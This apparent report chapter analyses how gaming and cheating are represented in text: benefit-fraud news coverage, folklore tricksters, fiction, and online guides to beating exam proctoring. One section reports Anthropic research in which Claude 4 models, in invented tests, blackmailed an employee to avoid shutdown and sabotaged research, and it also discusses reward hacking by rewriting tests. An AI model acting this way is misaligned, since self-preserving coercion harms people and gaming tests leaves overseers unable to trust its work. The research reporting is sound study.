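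The same thing happens in routine records outside science. In *Falsification of home rapid antigen lateral flow tests during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 5.7% of respondents to a direct question admitted reporting a negative result without taking a test, and 4.6% admitted reporting a positive result as negative. These are shares of people, not of reports. Like the falsified ambulance times, the false reports look the same as true ones.

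How much gaming a reader could detect from the text varies widely. Anyone who compares code that returns memorized answers with its tests can see the gaming, even if no comment mentions it. Paper-mill articles may be recognizable from phrases that recur across hundreds of them. A single well-written fake review contains nothing that distinguishes it from a genuine one. These differences affect what a model might learn from such text, because it can learn only patterns that the text contains.

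Honest writers also repeat gamed results. A systematic review pools the results of all the studies it can find on a question, and its authors normally take those results at face value. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* reports a search of 200,000 articles that found 299 life-science reviews with paper-mill articles in their evidence. Most of these reviews used only one such article. The reviewers had repeated the invented results in good faith and in their own words. The search could detect only paper-mill articles that journals had already retracted.

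## News coverage of scandals

A detected act of gaming becomes news only if it interests a journalist. The average number of documents per act of gaming, g, depends on the chance that someone detects the act, the chance that someone writes up a detected case, and the number of documents per written-up case. Journalists largely determine the last two. News also adds to s, the documents that show gaming without recording a particular act.

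### What gets a case into the newspaper

News coverage of benefit fraud in Britain can be compared with the fraud itself, because the government estimates how much fraud there is and researchers have counted the articles. Like doping, benefit fraud can stand in for gaming, because a claimant who hides earnings still passes the eligibility check. For *Benefits stigma in Britain*, Baumberg, Bell and colleagues collected 6,612 articles about working-age benefits that eight national newspapers published between 1995 and 2011.

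Most benefit fraud makes a poor news story. In Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, the largest category of fraud is undeclared earnings, mainly from self-employment, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' yearly estimate, *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). A typical case would be a window cleaner who leaves a few jobs off his monthly return.

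The newspaper cases that Baumberg and colleagues describe are much odder. One involved an actor in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. Others involved people who claimed disability benefits while jiving in a competition or appearing on *The X Factor*. A weak link to a celebrity also helped a case get coverage, as when a pop star's sister was accused of fraud.

Suppose investigators catch a man who claims a disability benefit, saying he can barely walk, but referees football matches at weekends. The contrast makes him far more likely to appear in a newspaper than someone whose fraud is less striking. A prosecution raises the chance further, and tabloids take many of their individual fraud stories from prosecutions. A hearing gives the reporter a name and a set of facts, and British law protects fair and accurate reports of what people say in court.

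### How one case becomes many documents

If four newspapers each cover the referee's charge, conviction and sentence in separate articles, they produce 12 articles about one man. Columnists may then use him as an example, and a later article about another cheat may mention him. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025) reprints an abstract in which the psychologists Daniel Effron and William Brady describe people hearing about the same viral transgression repeatedly, from different news sources and individuals. They argue that repeated exposure to the same information dulls the emotional response, which may be one reason coverage of a case eventually stops.

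A case can also lead to articles that are mostly about something else. Baumberg and colleagues distinguish three levels of treatment. An article may report only the facts, present the case as part of a pattern, or use the pattern to support a general claim about the benefits system. They give the example of a 2010 *Daily Express* article about a jobless family of 11 who received £42,000 a year and had moved to a seven-bedroom house. The article then cited 100,000 households whose benefits exceeded most workers' wages and quoted a campaigner on families "abusing the welfare system". Fewer than 200 families of that size were on benefits in Britain. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that the family had broken or gamed a rule, but a reader could easily count the article as one about cheating.

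| Stage | What it raises in the odds formula |
|---|---|
| The case is odd, involves a known name or has someone to blame | Chance that someone writes it up |
| The case goes to court | Chance that someone writes it up, and documents per written-up case |
| Several newspapers follow it, and later articles recall it | Documents per written-up case |
| Ministers, campaigners and columnists discuss fraud in general | s, the documents with no particular act behind them |

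### Benefit fraud in the press and in the official figures

Baumberg and colleagues searched all their articles for words such as "cheat" and "fiddle", and found at least one fraud term in 29.8% of them. The share ranged from 21.2% in the *Guardian* to 39.0% in the *Sun*. Because an article about something else may mention fraud in passing, the researchers also read a fifth of the articles to see whether fraud made up a substantial part of the content. In the five newspapers with complete records, fraud made up a substantial part of 22% of articles up to mid-2003 and 18% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

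| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Articles on benefits that use a fraud term, 1995–2011 | 29.8% |
| Articles in which fraud is a substantial theme | 18–22% |
| Public's median estimate of fraud among out-of-work claimants, 2012 | 25% |
| Official fraud rate for out-of-work benefits, 2011–12 | 2.0% |
| Official fraud rate for all benefits, 2025–26 | 2.2% of spending |
| Official fraud rate for Universal Credit, 2025–26 | 6.8% of spending |

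DWP bases the official rates on checks of a sample of claims, so they don't depend on which cases happen to come to light. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) puts the share of spending subject to sampling at 91%. For benefits it has never measured, DWP assumes a rate, usually from a similar benefit. When Baumberg and colleagues wrote, officers interviewed each claimant in the sample and also recorded fraud if a claimant gave up a benefit apparently to avoid the interview. The definition requires only a suspicion of fraudulent intent, so the count may include some honest people, and it misses well-hidden fraud.

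Fraud is also only part of what DWP overpays. In 2025–26, it overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, or about £6.8 billion. Mistakes by claimants (0.6 points) and officials (0.4 points) accounted for the other £3.1 billion. O'Donnell (2026) reported the figures for the broadcaster GB News under the headline *DWP crisis as nearly £10BILLION lost to benefit payment fraud and errors*, which gives only the combined sum. A reader who took all of it for fraud would overestimate fraud by almost half.

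The 2.0% and 2.2% figures cover different benefits, so their similarity doesn't show that little has changed. The earlier figure is for out-of-work benefits, while the later one includes the State Pension, which makes up almost half of spending and has almost no fraud. Universal Credit is closer to the old out-of-work benefits, though many of its claimants have jobs. DWP advises caution with long comparisons because the mix of benefits has changed so much.

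More seriously, the official headline rates are shares of money, while the public was estimating a share of people. In Universal Credit, overpayments of all kinds make up 8.5% of the money but affect 21% of claims. If the 2.0% for 2011–12 is also a share of money, the share of claimants committing fraud could have been two or three times as high, perhaps 5%.

Even so, fraud is far more common in the press than in behavior. At a fraud rate of 2%, the odds of fraud are about 1 to 49. In the articles, they are about 1 to 2.4 if one fraud term is enough to count an article, and between 1 to 3.5 and 1 to 4.6 if fraud has to be a substantial theme. The odds in text are therefore 11 to 21 times the odds in behavior, or four to eight times if the fraud rate is 5%.

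Most of this excess comes from coverage of policy and statistics rather than reports of individual cheats. Baumberg and colleagues classified news articles by what prompted them. Among those that used a fraud term, policy prompted 45% and statistics 23%, while stories about individuals made up just under a third. The May 2026 figures show how such coverage arises. In a statement that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a minister called the welfare system "a deliberate target for both organised crime groups and opportunistic individuals". The GB News article followed two days later, and neither depended on a new case of fraud.

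The amount of coverage can change for reasons unrelated to how much people cheat. References to fraud peaked in the late 1990s. Baumberg and colleagues attribute the peak to the Labour government, which had promised radical welfare reform, produced little of it and promoted a crackdown on fraud instead.

The public's estimate is much closer to the press rate than to the official one. In the 2012 survey, which defined fraud as deliberately deceiving the government to get benefits, respondents estimated how many of every 100 out-of-work claimants committed it. Their median estimate was 25 and the mean was 29. An earlier survey used the phrase "falsely claiming", which many people take to include playing the system legally, and the median estimates were 30 for disability benefits and 35 for unemployment benefits.

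It is unclear whether people got the rate from their newspapers. People who read the more hostile newspapers did estimate more fraud, but they may have chosen those newspapers because they already distrusted claimants. The similarity between 25% and 29.8% could also be a coincidence.

### Causes of death in the news

Deaths are a useful comparison because governments count nearly all of them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and for terrorism the ratio was more than 18,000.

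The figure for terrorism is inflated. Acisu (2025), who describes the method behind the comparison, notes that the article count includes terrorism in conflicts and articles that are not about deaths. The death count covers only the 16 people terrorists killed in the United States that year. But these problems can't explain why heart disease and cancer get so little attention. Acisu also repeated the analysis on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results, so the pattern is not limited to three newsrooms.

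According to Our World in Data, almost 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another such death is not news. A rare death is new, and reporters can name the victim and tell their story. The same reasoning explains why the news covers a referee who cheats but not a window cleaner who does.

If rarity attracts coverage, then g falls as gaming becomes more common. The scandal-prone field in the earlier illustration had a behavior rate of 10%, with five documents per act of gaming and 0.05 per honest act, which gave a text rate of 92%. If gaming there had been ten times rarer, at 1%, and each act had produced ten times as many documents, at 50, the text rate would have been 91%. Gaming could therefore become ten times more common while its share of the documents hardly changed.

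This example assumes that coverage falls exactly in proportion, but real coverage may not. Still, Our World in Data cites research that found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of changes in media coverage.

### Whether negative and moral wording spreads further

The words in a story may also affect how many people read it and pass it on. The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, run from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one extra negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about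 1.42%.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. It also found that negative words helped, but it found no clear effect of positive words. A model using several features of wording picked the better headline 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since both studies used Upworthy's experiments, their agreement is a check on the analysis, not an independent replication.

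Robertson and colleagues found that words expressing sadness raised the click rate, words expressing fear lowered it and words expressing anger had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered the click rate, which is some evidence against the idea that people click on scandals because they enjoy condemning someone.

People may share things for different reasons, because others can see what they share. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) applied the same method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two. To show how easily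 such data produce false patterns, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections. In five, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a large replication planned in advance, which found a 15% increase in sharing per word, and a meta-analysis, which found an average increase of 12% (confidence interval 6% to 19%). These results make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of its three topics. They do not fully answer the objection about letters, because a correlation can recur in many collections of tweets without the words causing the sharing.

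Who gets the blame may matter more. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that each word referring to political opponents was associated with 67% more sharing, compared with 10% for a moral-emotional word, though this evidence is also correlational. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, moral-emotional posts spread widely when people blamed an individual, but the effect was weak or reversed for structural problems. On this evidence, a doctor who falsifies records should attract more attention than a target that leads hundreds of GP surgeries to refuse advance bookings.

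Wording alone can't account for much of the excess in the benefit figures. At 2.3% per word, it would take about 100 negative words to multiply the clicks on a headline by ten. Even at 12% per word, a tenfold increase in sharing would take 20 moral-emotional words. However, the Upworthy experiments compared headlines for the same story. They didn't test whether a story about a scandal gets more clicks than a dull story, and editors choose the story before the headline.

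### What keeps detected cases out of the news

Other pressures reduce coverage of gaming, mostly by making it less likely that someone writes up a detected case. Libel law is one of them. In England, a newspaper that accuses a named person of fraud and defends the accusation as true has to prove it. A conviction removes most of the legal risk, but lawful gaming never leads to one. A reporter would have to show that a company followed a rule while defeating its purpose, and the company could reply that it had complied. This probably tilts coverage towards gaming that is also a crime.

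Confidential settlements can keep a case out of text altogether, even after the gaming is detected. An employer that catches a manager inflating sales figures may prefer a quiet departure to a public dispute, and both sides may agree not to disclose what happened.

Other schemes are too dull to attract much news coverage on their own. The 48-hour target for doctors' appointments affected many patients, but explaining how it was gamed takes several sentences about booking rules, and nobody went to prison. The gaming became a national story when a voter raised it with the prime minister during an election campaign. Without that kind of attention, a technical scheme may appear only in an audit report, which is a single document however many people took part.

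Coverage also depends on location. If no local newspaper sends a reporter to court, the only record of an ordinary conviction may be the court's own. Baumberg and colleagues counted articles only from national newspapers, which have little reason to cover an ordinary case in a small town.

Newspapers may widely cover a fabricated study with exciting results when it first appears, but those articles present the results as true, so they don't count as text about gaming. Comparing the total attention that retracted and sound papers receive would therefore be little help in estimating how often gaming appears in text, unless the comparison separated coverage before the fraud was exposed from coverage afterward.

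### Coverage per detected case and per act

The benefit figures also give a rough idea of how few acts of gaming become news. About 1,970 of the 6,612 articles use a fraud term. If just under a third of those fraud articles concern individuals, that is around 36 stories a year. Suppose a million people claimed out-of-work benefits in a typical year, which is a low figure, and 2% of them committed fraud. That would be 20,000 fraudulent claimants, or about 550 for every story. The search will have missed some stories, but even if it missed nine out of ten, at least 98% of fraudulent claimants would never have appeared in one.

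Benefit fraud makes up a larger share of news coverage than of actual claims because honest claimants are even less likely to be covered than fraudulent ones. In many other fields, honest conduct leaves plenty of text. Race results, for example, list every athlete, whether or not they doped. In such fields, the corpus as a whole can understate cheating even when the press writes a great deal about each exposed cheat.

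The odds formula gives the exact condition. Let d be the detection probability and k the average number of documents per detected case, so that g = dk. A detected case of gaming gets more coverage than an honest act when k is greater than h. The text rate is lower than the behavior rate when dk is less than h. Leaving aside texts with no act behind them, both are true when

h < k < h/d.

This range widens as the detection probability falls. For fraud at large American companies, where d is about one-third, a detected case needs only three times as many documents as an honest act for the text rate to match the behavior rate. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, tests caught about 0.5% of athletes, while the surveys suggested that at least 30% had doped in the past year. If the ratio of these figures is treated as a detection probability, it is about one in 60, so each positive test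 would need about 60 times as many documents as a clean athlete.

In the routine box-ticking example, gaming makes up 10% of acts, one case in 50 comes to light, and an honest act leaves 0.05 documents on average. Suppose that journalists write an average of 0.5 documents about each detected case, ten times as many as an honest act leaves. Even then, only 2.2% of the documents show gaming. For that share to reach 10%, journalists would have to write five times as much about each detected case.

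## Cheats and tricksters in fiction

Unlike a journalist, a novelist can write about a cheat who never existed. Fiction therefore adds almost nothing to g, the documents that real acts of gaming produce, but it does add to s and r, the documents not produced by such acts. The share of fiction that shows gaming depends on what makes a good story.

### Why plots favor gaming

*Learning a Better Motif Index* (Yarlott and Finlayson, 2016) describes a Russian folktale in which a fox makes the Tsar believe that a man named Bukhtan is very rich. The fox pretends to need a large bucket to measure Bukhtan's money, and the Tsar takes this as a sign of wealth, since anyone who measures money by the bucket is presumably rich. This is gaming because the fox produces the sign even though Bukhtan doesn't have the wealth.

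The story needs an obstacle, and here it is Bukhtan's lack of money. He could work and save for 20 years, but that would make a dull story. The trick takes one scene, and the audience enjoys being in on it. It also succeeds because the storyteller decides that it does, while a real Tsar might have asked to see the money.

A narrator can also reveal gaming that no character discovers. Readers can know what the fox is doing even if the Tsar never learns, so gaming that is unlikely to be detected can still appear in fiction.

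Fiction can therefore distort how often gaming occurs, how often it succeeds, and how people judge it. These distortions can run in different directions. If cheats appeared in every tale and always went to prison, the tales would exaggerate how common cheating is and understate how often it succeeds.

### Counting deception in folktales

Folklorists have built large catalogues of plot elements, which makes these elements easier to count in folktales than in novels or films. The best known catalogue is Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, which lists more than 46,000 motifs and has a chapter on deception. A motif is a small element that recurs across tales, such as a troll under a bridge. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives* divides its deception chapter into groups that include contests won by deception, deceptive bargains, and thefts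 and cheats.

Some of these motifs are gaming in the strict sense. Hollins University's *ENG 275*, a guide for a literature course, gives the example of somebody winning an eating contest by using a bag with a hole in it. The contest is supposed to show who can eat the most, but the winner makes food disappear without eating it. The chapter also includes motifs that aren't gaming because they involve no rule or check, such as blinding an enemy with chili powder.

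We can't use the index to measure how common deception is in stories, because Thompson selected for the unusual. Alyami and Finlayson (2026), in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, quote his requirement that a motif have "something unusual and striking about it". Eating and sleeping don't qualify unless something remarkable accompanies them, so the index includes cheating in an eating contest but omits ordinary dinners and most other everyday conduct.

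The size of the deception chapter wouldn't help either, because it would partly measure how finely Thompson chose to divide the motifs. Jokisch (2025), in *Towards a Machine-Readable Classification System based on Thompson's Motif-Index*, calls the index "neither exhaustive nor well balanced". Its smallest chapter has 172 motifs and its largest, on magic, has 8,282.

Jokisch analyzed 1,969 narratives from 19 indigenous South American cultures, using motifs that the editors of an anthology had assigned. "Murder by strategy" appears in 84 of the narratives (4.3%) and "fatal deception into trickster's power" in 78 (4.0%). Both are among the ten most common motifs. The most common, "inattention to warnings," appears in 186 (9.4%). At least 4% of the tales therefore contain a deadly deception, and the true share is probably higher, since the second motif alone has 104 more specific versions that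 are counted separately. However, luring someone to their death is not usually gaming, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often gaming appears in the tales.

Indexes also miss most repetitions. An index to the *Arabian Nights* lists 12 places where the viper motif or one of its variants appears, but Alyami and Finlayson found at least 175 with a hand-checked keyword search. They then trained a language model to find motifs in the text. It scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false matches. A similar program could count deception in novels and film scripts, which would measure its frequency in text much better than any index can.

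### How often tricksters succeed

The best numbers on how often tricksters succeed come from *Folklore*, by the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019). They used a catalogue by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin that records which of 2,564 motifs occur in the oral traditions of 958 societies. They searched it for words related to "cheat", "deceive" and "trick", and found 281 motifs, or 11%. About 15 online workers read each motif and judged whether the character behaved antisocially and whether the character succeeded. The economists classified each motif by the most common answer.

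The workers classed 57 of the motifs as not antisocial. The trickster succeeded in 46% of the other 224 and failed or was punished in 36%. The outcome was unclear in about a fifth (46 motifs). The shares add up to slightly over 100% because ties counted in both categories. In one of the failures, a motif found in 26 societies, an impostor takes credit for a hero's deeds until a powerful woman finds the real hero and rejects the impostor.

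Tricksters succeed in about 56% of the cases with a clear outcome. Other characters in difficulty seem to do better. Michalopoulos and Xue had workers classify 87 motifs about challenges and competitions in a similar way. The characters succeeded in 48% of these motifs and came to harm in 19%, which is a success rate of about 72% among those with a clear outcome.

Real cheats may also succeed more often than tricksters. The estimate based on Arthur Andersen's clients is that about two-thirds of fraud at large American companies goes undetected, and drug tests miss an even larger share of doping. If success means getting away with it, these folktales make cheating look riskier than it is. The comparison is loose because an undetected fraud can still fail to make money and a motif is not a single act, but it is a reason to doubt that fiction exaggerates how often gaming works.

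News probably distorts the success rate of cheating much more than fiction does. Reporters mostly write about cheats who have been caught, so nearly every individual cheat in the news has already failed. Suppose a corpus contains 500 news reports about caught cheats and 50 fictional stories about cheats, and the cheat succeeds in 56% of the stories. Gaming then succeeds in 28 of the 550 documents, or about 5%. Adding more fiction would bring the success rate in this corpus closer to the real one, but it would also make gaming look more common.

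The folklore figures are limited because Berezkin's catalogue records whether a motif exists in a society, not how often people told it. Researchers have studied 700 European variants of "The Kind and the Unkind Girls", which the catalogue treats as one motif. A famous tale in which the trickster wins therefore counts the same as an obscure one in which he loses. The catalogue also omits motifs found in only one tradition, and it reflects the tastes of the people who collected the tales. Many of the early collectors were missionaries.

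### How stories judge tricksters

A trickster can succeed without the audience approving. Yarlott and Finlayson describe Old Man Coyote, a figure in the folklore of the Crow people. He creates the earth and its animals, but he is also lazy. He deliberately botches a ritual that produces food so that his guests will feel obliged to perform it properly, and then he eats for free. His tricks often backfire on him. He would be hard to label simply as a hero or a villain.

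Whether readers approve of a trick often depends on who the victim is. Thompson's deception chapter includes a girl who escapes disguised as a man and a thief who becomes a monk in order to rob a monastery. Both pretend to be something they are not, but most readers would side with the girl.

The numbers are little help in judging whether people approve of trickery. The workers in the folklore study used a single category for tricksters who failed and tricksters who were punished, so the data don't distinguish a plan that goes wrong from one that the village condemns. Berezkin also did not try to record the moral of a story. Workers classed 57 motifs as not antisocial, which suggests that some trickery seems harmless or justified. However, the search included loosely related words such as "confuse", so some of these motifs may not involve trickery.

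Michalopoulos and Xue found that trust tends to be higher in countries whose folklore more often shows tricksters being punished or failing. For each country, they took the share of motifs in which antisocial behavior is punished or fails and subtracted the share in which it isn't explicitly punished. The average was −2.5 percentage points, so slightly more motifs were of the second kind. Where the measure was one standard deviation higher, trust was about 0.35 standard deviations higher, based on a survey question about whether most people can be trusted. The measure accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in trust between countries.

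A similar pattern appeared among 6,554 children of immigrants in Europe. Those whose parents came from countries where tricksters are less successful in stories were more trusting than others living in the same country. Present-day local institutions therefore can't be the whole explanation. But parents pass on much more than stories, so this isn't good evidence that the stories cause the trust.

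Attitudes may also shape stories. Michalopoulos and Xue expect a community that tolerates little cheating to tell stories in which cheats are punished. If such communities also have less cheating, whether cheats are punished in a community's stories would be some evidence of how common cheating is there. This is a guess, because the study measured trust and not cheating.

### How much of a corpus is fiction

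Companies that build leading models don't publish a full breakdown of their training text by genre, so fiction's share is uncertain. The Pile, an older open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, gives a rough idea. About 15% of its weight came from collections of books, which mixed fiction with non-fiction, and some of the web pages in the rest of the corpus will have been stories too. It seems plausible that fiction made up 5% to 15% of that corpus, but the share could easily be lower in newer ones that contain far more web text.

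Even a small share can matter when other text rarely shows gaming. If f is the share of documents on a subject that are fiction, the overall text rate is

t = f × (rate in fiction) + (1 − f) × (rate in other text).

If 1% of the documents about safety checklists were stories, and half of those stories involved somebody signing without looking, the text rate in the routine box-ticking example would more than triple, from 0.2% to 0.7%. In the scandal-prone field, the same amount of fiction would lower the text rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

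A novel contributes more training text than many short articles combined, but perhaps only one chapter of it concerns the cheat. Fiction could therefore make up a tenth of a corpus but much more or less than a tenth of the corpus's text about gaming.

A good predictor also relies more on texts that open like the current one than on the corpus as a whole, so fiction should have the most influence when a situation looks like the start of a story.

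### When a test resembles a story

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that fiction affects what a model does. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, wanted to know why Claude 4 models had behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI has access to company emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the AI down and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. Blackmail is not gaming, but fiction could help explain both.

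The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident, training on other tasks might have done so, or safety training might have left a gap where the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think this gap is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in these tests the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. In later experiments, reinforcement learning focused on harmlessness made models behave better, which the researchers take as evidence against the first two explanations.

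They hypothesize more specifically that the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. The blackmail test resembles one. In a real inbox, an affair and a planned shutdown might be unrelated, but a novelist who mentions an affair in the opening pages probably intends to use it in the plot.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the AI turns to blackmail in 70% of stories with this opening but in only 0.1% of real situations like it. A predictor that assigns equal probability to the text being a story or a real record would predict blackmail about 35% of the time. That figure would fall if fewer of the stories ended in blackmail or if the situation looked less like fiction.

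Changing the AI's name gave some support to this hypothesis. In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think that another name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation. The result also doesn't show where the bad behavior came from, because it would be the same if the model had learned that behavior from news reports instead of novels.

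The researchers then had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and didn't target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then trained it on generic chat transcripts. A comparison model got the transcripts without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

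A larger training set of positive stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To see what stories contributed, the researchers also added about 12,000 of them to their other documents. This reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the character's thoughts and feelings, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers wrote them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they don't know whether that was necessary, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

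The stories totaled only 14 million tokens, which would be about one part in 700,000 of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Mixed evenly into a corpus that size, they would barely change how often anything appears in it. They probably had a large effect because the model saw them after pretraining and in concentrated form. Fiction's share of the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a model's behavior.

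Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations, which makes it possible to compare showing good behavior with explaining it.

| Added training | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI declines to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
| The same, but the AI reasons about its values | Same average | 22% | about 3% |
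| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | Same average | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because it uses a different measure and starting point. In the first three rows, examples of the right action had much less effect than examples that also gave reasons for it. The researchers added fiction partly because a narrator can give a character's reasons. If the same holds for gaming, the way a story explains and judges a cheat could matter as much as how often cheats appear.

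When the researchers gave a smaller model further reinforcement learning, the versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage. Anthropic has used these methods in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which had a misbehavior rate of 0% on this set of tests.

### Whether science fiction was the source

These experiments show that adding stories changes behavior, but not that science fiction caused the bad behavior in the first place. Kutasov and colleagues say only that it most likely did. Anthropic was less cautious on social media. Leistner, in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, quotes the company as saying it believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Internet text includes much more than fiction, such as news reports and forum arguments about the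 dangers of AI.

Stories about well-behaved AI characters could reduce blackmail wherever the tendency came from, even if the model learned it from text about human blackmailers. The stories might also have worked as moral instruction, because a model wrote them to follow the constitution. The comparison model in the 14-million-token experiment had no extra documents, so the result can't separate the effect of well-behaved AI characters from the effect of reading about good conduct in general. Stories about honest human accountants would have been a useful comparison.

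A direct test would be to pretrain two models, identical except that only one sees science fiction about dangerous AI, and check whether the other blackmails less. Controlled pretraining on text about AI misbehavior, covered in a later section, comes closer to this test than adding stories about well-behaved AI after pretraining.

The evidence is weaker still for gaming. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments encouraged it. Everyday reward hacking also looks much less like fiction than a secret affair and an imminent shutdown do. A prompt with a programming task and a failing test resembles a software repository, so novels probably have little influence on whether the model fixes the code or rewrites the test.

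## Guides to beating checks

A guide here means any text that offers readers a way around a check, such as a video for exam candidates, a forum answer about search rankings or an advert from a company that writes students' essays. Guides may matter more than fiction for everyday gaming, because a page that explains how to get past an automated test resembles a programming task much more than a novel does. Like a novel, a guide usually isn't based on a particular act of gaming, so it adds to s in the odds formula and not to g.

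### Why the number of guides doesn't follow the number of acts

Suppose a website publishes an article on getting a weak job application past the software that many employers use to screen applicants. Each person who follows the advice adds an act of gaming, but the article is one document whether 50 people follow it, 50,000 people follow it, or nobody reads it.

Since s is the number of documents divided by the number of real acts, it falls as acts increase if the number of guides stays the same. With 500 guides and a million exam sittings, s is 0.0005. If the sittings rise to ten million and nobody writes another guide, s falls to 0.00005, even if the rate of cheating doesn't change.

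People write guides to beating checks when they expect an audience, so the guides cover checks that are standardized, widely faced and important to those who face them, such as exams, search rankings, job screening and tax rules. A trick for a national exam is useful to candidates across the country, but perhaps only a dozen people could use one for a single warehouse's safety checklist, and they can ask each other.

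Almost no one writes guides to gaming targets at work. When a surgery refused advance bookings to meet the 48-hour target, a colleague could have explained the practice to a new receptionist in one sentence. Writing it down would have helped few people and created evidence of the gaming.

Guides can also accumulate without any increase in gaming. An old guide can stay online long after the check has changed, and websites funded by advertising can copy a popular guide at almost no cost. Defenders also write guides, some of them as warnings, because anyone who wants a loophole closed has to explain it. Academic papers on cheating are an example. In their paper *YouTube*, Seitz, Orsini and Gringle (2011) advise teachers to watch cheating videos to learn the methods, and they describe many of those methods themselves.

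### Videos about cheating in online exams

During the pandemic, many universities began using remote proctoring software, which watches candidates through a webcam and restricts what they can do on their computers. Simko, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Modern problems require modern solutions*, collected 137 videos about evading it, 120 from TikTok and 17 from YouTube. They started with a search that a student might make and followed hashtags and recommendations until new searches returned mostly the same videos.

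The TikTok videos ranged from 4 views to 7.9 million. The median was 3,018 and the mean was about 256,000, and the most-viewed video accounted for roughly a quarter of all the views. In 2011, Seitz and colleagues had found views even more concentrated on YouTube, where one of the 43 videos in their sample had more than half of the 12 million total views.

Cheating itself is common. Newton and Essex (2023), in *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase*, pooled 25 samples totaling 4,672 university students, and 44.7% admitted to cheating in an online exam. The figure was 29.9% before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. Nearly all the samples consisted of whoever chose to respond, and Newton and Essex think the surveys probably understate cheating. These figures are shares of students who cheated at least once, so the share of exams involving cheating would be lower.

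By a rough calculation, students who cheated far outnumber the videos. The United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and Australia had about 22.6 million students in 2016–17, according to figures that Lancaster and Salasevicius (2023) reproduce in *An International Comparison of Discipline Integration of the Commercial Contract Cheating Industry*. If half of them cheated in an online exam during the pandemic, there were about 80,000 students who cheated for every video in the collection. Even if the search missed 99 videos out of 100, there would be about 800 per video.

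The timing also suggests that the number of videos followed the spread of remote proctoring more than the amount of cheating. Students were already cheating in online exams before 2020, but the vast majority of the videos date from 2020 to 2022, when far more students faced remote proctoring. Older videos may have disappeared, though. When Simko and colleagues returned to their collection in 2024, they could not open 44 of the videos, which had been removed, made private or listed under the wrong address.

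Many of the videos are not serious advice. One creator used a pet dog as a hiding place for notes. Other videos promote software for sale, which Simko and colleagues suspect may not do what the sellers promise, and some commenters complained that a method had failed in the exam. A count of documents gives a joke, an advert and an outdated tip the same weight as a method that works. It also misses what students share only in private.

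A text corpus would contain little of the videos, but it could contain their titles, transcripts and comments. Seitz and colleagues counted almost 89,000 comments on 42 of the videos they studied, or about 2,100 per video. Most of the text associated with a popular guide may therefore come from people reacting to it.

### Companies that sell essays

Fewer students buy essays than cheat in online exams, but the sellers, known as essay mills, make up a large share of the search results students see when they look for help. Lancaster and Salasevicius ran 1,008 Google searches for each of four cities on one day in September 2020 and collected the first page of results. A program classified 49% of the 41,401 results as essay mills, and these came from 1,192 sites. The program had labelled 94% of test pages correctly.

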